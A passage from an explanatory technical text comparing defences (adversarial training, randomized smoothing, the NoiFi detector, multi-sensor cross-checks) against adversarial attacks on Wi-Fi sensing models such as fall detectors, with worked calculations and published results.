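E is the average over the training examples, and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. For each batch of windows, the program holds the parameters fixed and runs an attack such as PGD to approximate the maximum. It then holds the perturbations fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed windows. It attacks again for the next batch because the model has changed. With a ten-step attack, each update takes roughly eleven times as long as in ordinary training.

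For a linear detector, the effect of the worst attack can be calculated exactly. If the attacker may change each input by up to ε, the attack lowers a fall's score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Suppose one input averages +0.03 during falls and −0.03 otherwise, another averages +0.005 and −0.005, and ε is 0.01. A weight w on the first input adds 0.03w to a fall's average score, and the attacker can remove only 0.01w of it. On the second input, the same weight adds 0.005w, which is less than the 0.01w the attacker can remove, so adversarial training pushes that weight towards zero. The model becomes harder to attack but loses some useful evidence, which is one reason adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean data.

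The program only approximates the maximum, so the model may learn to resist one method of attack and remain open to others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Indoor Localization With Channel State Information Tensors*, trained a Wi-Fi localization model on one-step perturbations. Under the strongest one-step attack in a cluttered laboratory, the ordinary model was right 36% of the time and the adversarially trained model 80%. The adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean data only slightly. They warn, however, that such a model remains vulnerable to other kinds of attack, and cite one that shifted and rotated images to defeat a network trained against small changes to individual values.

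### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that does not depend on the attack. The software makes many copies of a window, adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every value, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If the model gives that answer to a noisy copy with probability p, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the combined answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so noise of 0.25 gives a radius of about 0.58. For p = 0.9 the radius is 0.32, and for p = 0.5 it is zero.

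The formula is derived from the worst possible model. A perturbation moves the whole cloud of noisy copies in one direction, and the most damaging boundary between two answers is flat and at right angles to that direction. If 99% of the copies lie on the correct side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. A perturbation of 0.3 moves the cloud by 1.2 standard deviations, which leaves 87% of the copies on the correct side. The share falls to half only when the perturbation reaches 0.58.

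The software has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. If it uses 100 copies and all get the same answer, it can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 93%, which gives a radius of 0.38. If it uses 100,000 copies and all get the same answer, the radius rises to 0.95.

These radii are tiny for sensor data. In a window of 14,000 values, noise of 0.25 per value has a norm of about 30, so the model has to work despite noise 51 times as large as the perturbation of 0.58 it is guaranteed to resist. If the values have a standard deviation of 1, the window's norm is 118, and that perturbation is 46 dB below the signal. The weakest attack that Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tried was larger, at 40 dB below the signal.

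### Results on Wi-Fi recordings

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes applied both defences to their five networks with perturbations or noise 20 dB below the signal. They then attacked the networks at −10 dB, which is ten times the energy, using 200 steps and ten restarts. The table gives average accuracy in percent. "Certified" is the share of windows for which smoothing guaranteed a correct answer.

| Task and dataset | Adversarial training: clean / attacked | Smoothing: clean / attacked | Smoothing: certified |
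|---|---|---|---|
| Activities, NTU-Fi | 95.2 / 36.3 | 93.7 / 28.6 | 82.1 |
| Activities, CSI-Bench | 84.4 / 9.0 | 77.8 / 22.5 | 39.1 |
| Identification, NTU-Fi | 95.8 / 99.9 | 96.5 / 97.8 | 82.5 |
| Identification, CSI-Bench | 97.6 / 98.5 | 99.6 / 99.8 | 86.1 |

Neither defence made activity recognition dependable under this attack. Results also varied widely between networks, which the averages do not show. For adversarial training on NTU-Fi activities, the standard deviation was 41 percentage points, so some networks must have resisted most attacks while others failed almost completely. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes describe the attack only by its energy limit, which suggests that it ignored the radio constraints. Perturbations that could be physically transmitted through a room might do less damage.

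The defences may explain little of the high identification accuracy under attack, since attacks on the undefended identification models seldom succeeded either. Accuracy is also higher under attack than on clean data in all four cases. A proper attack cannot raise accuracy, because the attacker could always leave a window unchanged, so the two figures were probably calculated from different windows.

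With smoothing on NTU-Fi activities, certified accuracy was 82.1% and accuracy under attack was 28.6%. These figures differ so much because they refer to perturbations of very different sizes. The average certified radius was 0.59. An NTU-Fi window has 85,500 values, so if the radius uses the scale of the normalized inputs, a perturbation at −10 dB has a norm of about 92, more than 150 times the radius.

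The results only partly support Gopalakrishnan and Hailes's conclusion that smoothing gives the strongest protection overall. Smoothing did better on attacked CSI-Bench activities and adds a guarantee, but adversarial training did better on NTU-Fi activities and kept more accuracy on clean CSI-Bench data.

Yin and colleagues got much better results for the model that recognizes 276 signs. The table gives attack success rates in percent for perturbations 33 dB below the signal, followed by clean accuracy and training time.

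| | No defence | Trained on one-step attacks | Trained on PGD | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack | 61.4 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| PGD | 89.5 | 14.8 | 13.6 | 29.1 |
| DeepFool | 91.2 | 74.9 | 45.6 | 13.8 |
| Clean accuracy | 98.6 | 93.1 | 86.7 | 98.8 |
| Training time | not given | 3.1 hours | 4.2 hours | 9 minutes |

Adversarial training worked well against the kinds of attack used in training but much less well against DeepFool, which was not used. Smoothing worked more evenly across attacks and did not reduce clean accuracy at this noise level. Training on larger perturbations did not solve the problem. When Yin and colleagues trained on PGD perturbations with five times as much energy, clean accuracy fell to 0.2%, about the same as guessing among 276 signs.

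Both defences also cut the success rate of universal perturbations from around 90% to about 2%, even though these perturbations had 40 times the energy of those in the table. However, the attacker computed them on an undefended substitute model. An attacker who expected a defence could train the substitute in the same way as the defended model, which might make the perturbations transfer better.

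The gap between the two studies is smaller than it looks because their decibel scales differ. For the sample waveform considered earlier, −33 dB on Yin and colleagues' scale is about −19 dB on the benchmark's. The benchmark therefore tested its defences against perturbations with roughly nine times as much energy, and it also used a more thorough search.

They used smoothing to certify 70.1% of windows, but only against perturbations 43 dB below the signal, which have a tenth of the energy of the white-box attacks in the table. For larger perturbations, they showed resistance only to the attacks they tried. Such results often turn out to be too optimistic. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, that a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack lowered almost all the robustness scores in the original papers. A better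 attack can lower any of the accuracies measured under attack in these two Wi-Fi studies, but it cannot break a correctly computed certificate.

### What the defences cost on a small device

Adversarial training slows training but not inference, whereas smoothing has to run the model once for every noisy copy of the input. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes estimate that, on a small device, their MLP needs 1.12 milliseconds to process an NTU-Fi activity window and LeNet needs 446. With 100 copies, the MLP would take about a tenth of a second. LeNet would take 45 seconds, which is far too slow for a fall detector that evaluates a new window every half second. Yin and colleagues used 100,000 copies to calculate each certificate, which at these speeds would take the MLP nearly two minutes and LeNet more than 12 hours.

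The MLP is fast but uses 43 mebibytes of memory, compared with 12 for LeNet. Storing its parameters as 8-bit numbers would cut this to about 11, but Gopalakrishnan and Hailes warn that the rounding could reduce accuracy and robustness.

Small models also tend to gain less from adversarial training. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, using transformers that identify how a radio signal encodes its data. This task differs from sensing, although its inputs are also radio measurements. After adversarial training, a model with 801,675 parameters was 63.1% accurate against PGD with perturbations 20 dB below the signal, while a model with 230,699 parameters was 50.8% accurate.

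The defence uses distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher". For each part of a signal, a transformer calculates how much weight to give every other part, and these weights form an attention map. The training program perturbs a signal to attack the student, feeds the perturbed signal to both models and trains the student to give the right answer with attention maps similar to the teacher's. These maps convey more about how the teacher handles a perturbation than its final answers would.

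The student reached about 63% accuracy against PGD, matching the large model, while an ordinary small model reached about 38%. The student's loss also changed much less with its input, with an average gradient norm of 0.015 compared with 0.066 for the ordinary model. Tiny gradients can make a model look more robust than it is, but a transfer test gives some evidence against that here. The student was right 80% of the time on perturbations that Zhang and colleagues transferred from another transformer, so these did less damage than the direct attack. If useless gradients had been protecting the student, the transferred perturbations would probably have done more.

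These experiments ran on a desktop graphics card, so they don't show how much time or energy the student needs on a low-power device.

### NoiFi: scrambling the noise

*Noise, Why Can't You Bend?* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) presents NoiFi, a defence that checks each input for signs of an attack and leaves the sensing model unchanged. Unlike random noise, an adversarial perturbation depends on an exact arrangement of values, and NoiFi uses this difference to detect attacks.

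The first step is to separate the noise from the signal. An autoencoder, which has learned to remove random noise from clean recordings, produces a cleaned version A(x) of the window x, and NoiFi subtracts it:

η = x − A(x)

It then makes five scrambled copies of η by shuffling the values into random positions. Each copy contains the same values, so it has the same energy. NoiFi feeds η and the copies into the sensing model and reads the 512 numbers that the model computes just before its answer, written F. The score is the average distance

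α = (1/5) · Σ ‖F(η) − F(ηᵢ)‖, for i = 1 to 5

where ηᵢ is a scrambled copy. If the score exceeds a threshold, NoiFi reports an attack.

The linear fall detector shows why this can work. An aligned perturbation of 0.01 per value shifted its score by 1.4. After shuffling, most of the perturbation's contributions to the score cancel, and the typical shift falls to about 0.012. Random noise of the same size shifts the score by about 0.012 both before and after shuffling.

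Shahriar and colleagues tested NoiFi on recordings of seven human activities and of eight movements by a robot arm. They set the threshold so that NoiFi flagged fewer than 1% of harmless inputs. The table gives the percentage of attacks that NoiFi detected.

| Attack | Human activities: white-box / black-box | Robot arm: white-box / black-box |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 45 / 45 | 100 / 100 |
| Repeated small steps (BIM) | 100 / 90 | 100 / 100 |
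| PGD | 99 / 84 | 100 / 97 |
| Universal perturbation | 100 / 100 | 100 / 93 |

In these tests, the chance that an attacked input scored higher than a harmless one ranged from 93.6% to 100%. This measure does not depend on the threshold.

NoiFi detected only 45 of 100 human-activity windows altered by the white-box one-step attack. The attack changed the model's answer for 72 of the 100, so at least 27 windows changed the answer without being detected. Shahriar and colleagues nevertheless attribute the low detection rate for one-step attacks to the weakness of those attacks. NoiSec, an earlier detector from some of the same researchers, detected all the black-box one-step attacks on human activities.

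Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be a nuisance in continuous use. A fall detector that checks a window every half second makes 7,200 checks an hour, so it could falsely report up to 72 attacks an hour. The check takes about 10 milliseconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card, but it runs the sensing model six more times for each window. With a network as slow as LeNet in the benchmark, those six runs alone would take 2.7 seconds.

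### Attackers who know about NoiFi

A knowledgeable attacker can look for a perturbation that fools the model and also gets a low score from NoiFi. Shahriar and colleagues simulated this with a version of PGD that maximizes

(loss of the sensing model) − w · (NoiFi score)

where w determines how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. Because the scrambling is random, the attack averages its gradient over ten rounds of scrambling at every step. As w increased, fewer attacks fooled the model, and NoiFi still separated the successful ones from harmless inputs almost perfectly.

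This is encouraging, but the simulated attacker did not use all the available information. The attack calculates the score from the perturbation, whereas NoiFi calculates it from what remains after subtracting the autoencoder's reconstruction from the window. An attacker could also look for a perturbation that the autoencoder reproduces as if it were signal. The subtraction would then remove the perturbation before NoiFi scrambled anything.

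The tests also exclude gradient-free attacks as too slow for live sensing. One such attack, HopSkipJump, took 37 seconds and 8,040 queries per window. That delay is a problem for an attacker who has to respond to each window as it arrives, but it matters less for a universal perturbation, which the attacker can prepare days earlier.

### NoiFi's harmless cases

None of the harmless inputs in these tests involved moved furniture. For the main test, the researchers shuffled adversarial perturbations and added them to clean windows. NoiFi makes its reference copies the same way, so these inputs suit the method almost perfectly. Further tests used Gaussian noise, random errors in about 1% of values, and small patches of interference. On all of them, NoiFi had at least a 97.9% chance of scoring an attacked input higher than a harmless one.

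A moved sofa could be harder to handle because the autoencoder learned to reproduce signals from the old layout and may fail to reproduce part of the signal in the new one. That part would contain the trace of a real movement, which forms an orderly pattern across neighbouring frequencies and time steps. Shuffling would destroy this pattern just as it destroys an attacker's, so NoiFi might report an attack every time someone walks across the room.

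The paper's definitions also do not cover a sofa that hides a fall. They class noise as harmless if it does not affect the model's answer and as adversarial if somebody crafted it to cause an error. The sofa affects the answer, but nobody put it there to cause an error.

### Does resistance to small perturbations help against clutter?

Adversarial robustness should help against random noise, because a model that resists the worst perturbation of a given size also resists any noise within that limit. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that this argument needs a mathematical description of the possible changes, and that most natural changes to an image have none. The effects that furniture could have on a Wi-Fi signal would be at least as hard to describe.

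Moving a sofa can change the signal by far more than a certified radius. In an earlier example, moving the sofa shifted the phase between a person's reflection and the steady wave by 33 degrees. When someone walks across the room, the amplitude rises and falls roughly like a sine wave, and shifting a sine wave by 33 degrees changes it by 2 · sin(16.7°), or 57% of its norm. For a window of 14,000 values with a standard deviation of 1, the change has a norm of 68, which is 117 times the certified radius of 0.58.

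A larger radius would need more noise. To guarantee an answer within a distance of 68 when p is 0.99, the software would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 29 to values with a standard deviation of 1, and no model could recognize anything in the result.

The model may still be right outside the radius. The 33-degree shift only changes when the peaks occur, and a training set of many walks contains peaks at every moment of the window. But if the sofa halves the reflection from someone who falls behind it, the change has a norm of 59, which is slightly smaller than that of the phase shift, and it could well hide the fall. Distance from the original signal is therefore a poor guide to whether a change in the room is dangerous.

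Most experiments that measure robustness to both attacks and natural changes are in image recognition. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested 55 models and found a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness among models with the same architecture. Adversarial training helped against attacks, while pretraining on more data or without labels helped with natural changes. An earlier comparison, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), found that methods that worked against artificial perturbations brought little or no consistent improvement on real changes. Only larger training sets helped broadly, and even 1,000 times as much data left most of the accuracy gap in place.

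Adversarial training can also make a model more dependent on its surroundings. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed a linear model that can use both "core" features, which indicate the answer, and "spurious" features, which only happen to accompany it in the training data. When the attacker had an L1 or L2 budget, adversarial training increased the model's reliance on spurious features. With an L∞ budget, this happened only if the spurious features were larger in scale than the core ones.

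Suppose the stronger input to the linear detector at the start of this section reflects a pattern of the room, and the weaker input reflects the fall. Adversarial training keeps the room's pattern, because an attacker can't easily reverse it, and discards the evidence of the fall. The detector then resists small perturbations but fails in another room.

Moayeri and colleagues also found that spurious patterns can improve adversarial robustness as long as they remain in the test data. If the benchmark's identification models partly recognize the building, as suggested earlier, this may help explain their near-perfect scores under attack.

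Neither Wi-Fi study reports how its defended models perform in a room missing from their training data, although Yin and colleagues report this test for undefended models. Some Wi-Fi systems calculate features such as speed, which carry over better between rooms than raw CSI does. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes leave open whether those features also resist attacks better or discard details that help a model resist them.

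Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by training the same network with and without each defence, attacking every version, then moving the furniture and testing them again. If the results for images also hold for sensing, the defended versions would do better than the undefended one under attack, but no better, or even worse, after the furniture is moved.

### Signals that no check on the measurement can catch

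If a metasurface produces measurements with the same probabilities as a person walking, any software check will reject the imitations as often as it rejects real walks. This is because a check divides the possible measurements into those it accepts and those it rejects, and real walks and imitations produce each measurement equally often. A check that wrongly rejects 1% of real walks therefore catches 1% of imitations.

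For an imperfect imitation, there is a limit:

P(reject an imitation) ≤ P(reject a real event) + D

D is the total variation distance between measurements of real events and measurements of imitations. It is the largest difference, over all sets of measurements, between the probability that a real event's measurement falls in the set and the probability that an imitation's does. If D is 0.05 and the check rejects 1% of real events, it can catch at most 6% of imitations. More computing power or a better neural network cannot raise this limit.

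NoiFi has another disadvantage against replays because it examines only what the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The autoencoder has learned to reproduce the signal of a person walking, so it would also reproduce an accurate imitation, leaving only ordinary noise to examine.

### Cross-checks between sensors

To do better, a system needs information from outside the measurement. If a metasurface imitated someone walking, a vibration sensor in the floor would record no footsteps, so an attacker would have to imitate both signals and synchronise them. The radio attacks described earlier each targeted one kind of sensor, so their success rates don't show how much protection a second kind would add.

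The protection depends partly on how the system handles disagreement between the sensors. If it raises an alarm only when both report a fall, an attacker can hide a real fall by defeating either one. Where missed falls are the main concern, the system should accept a report from either sensor, but an attacker can then cause a false alarm by fooling just one.

The sensors also have to respond differently to the attack. A second Wi-Fi receiver listening to the same router would not help detect a changed preamble, because the change multiplies the channel estimate by the same factor at both receivers. It should be more useful against a metasurface, whose reflections reach the two receivers over different routes, so settings chosen for one would generally look wrong at the other.

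Ordinary disturbances can defeat a combination of sensors too, as the noisy day did with Kimura and colleagues' microphones and geophones. Sensors can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as a thick carpet that muffles footsteps. A cross-check can show that at least one sensor is wrong, but other evidence is needed to find out which one, and whether anybody caused the error.
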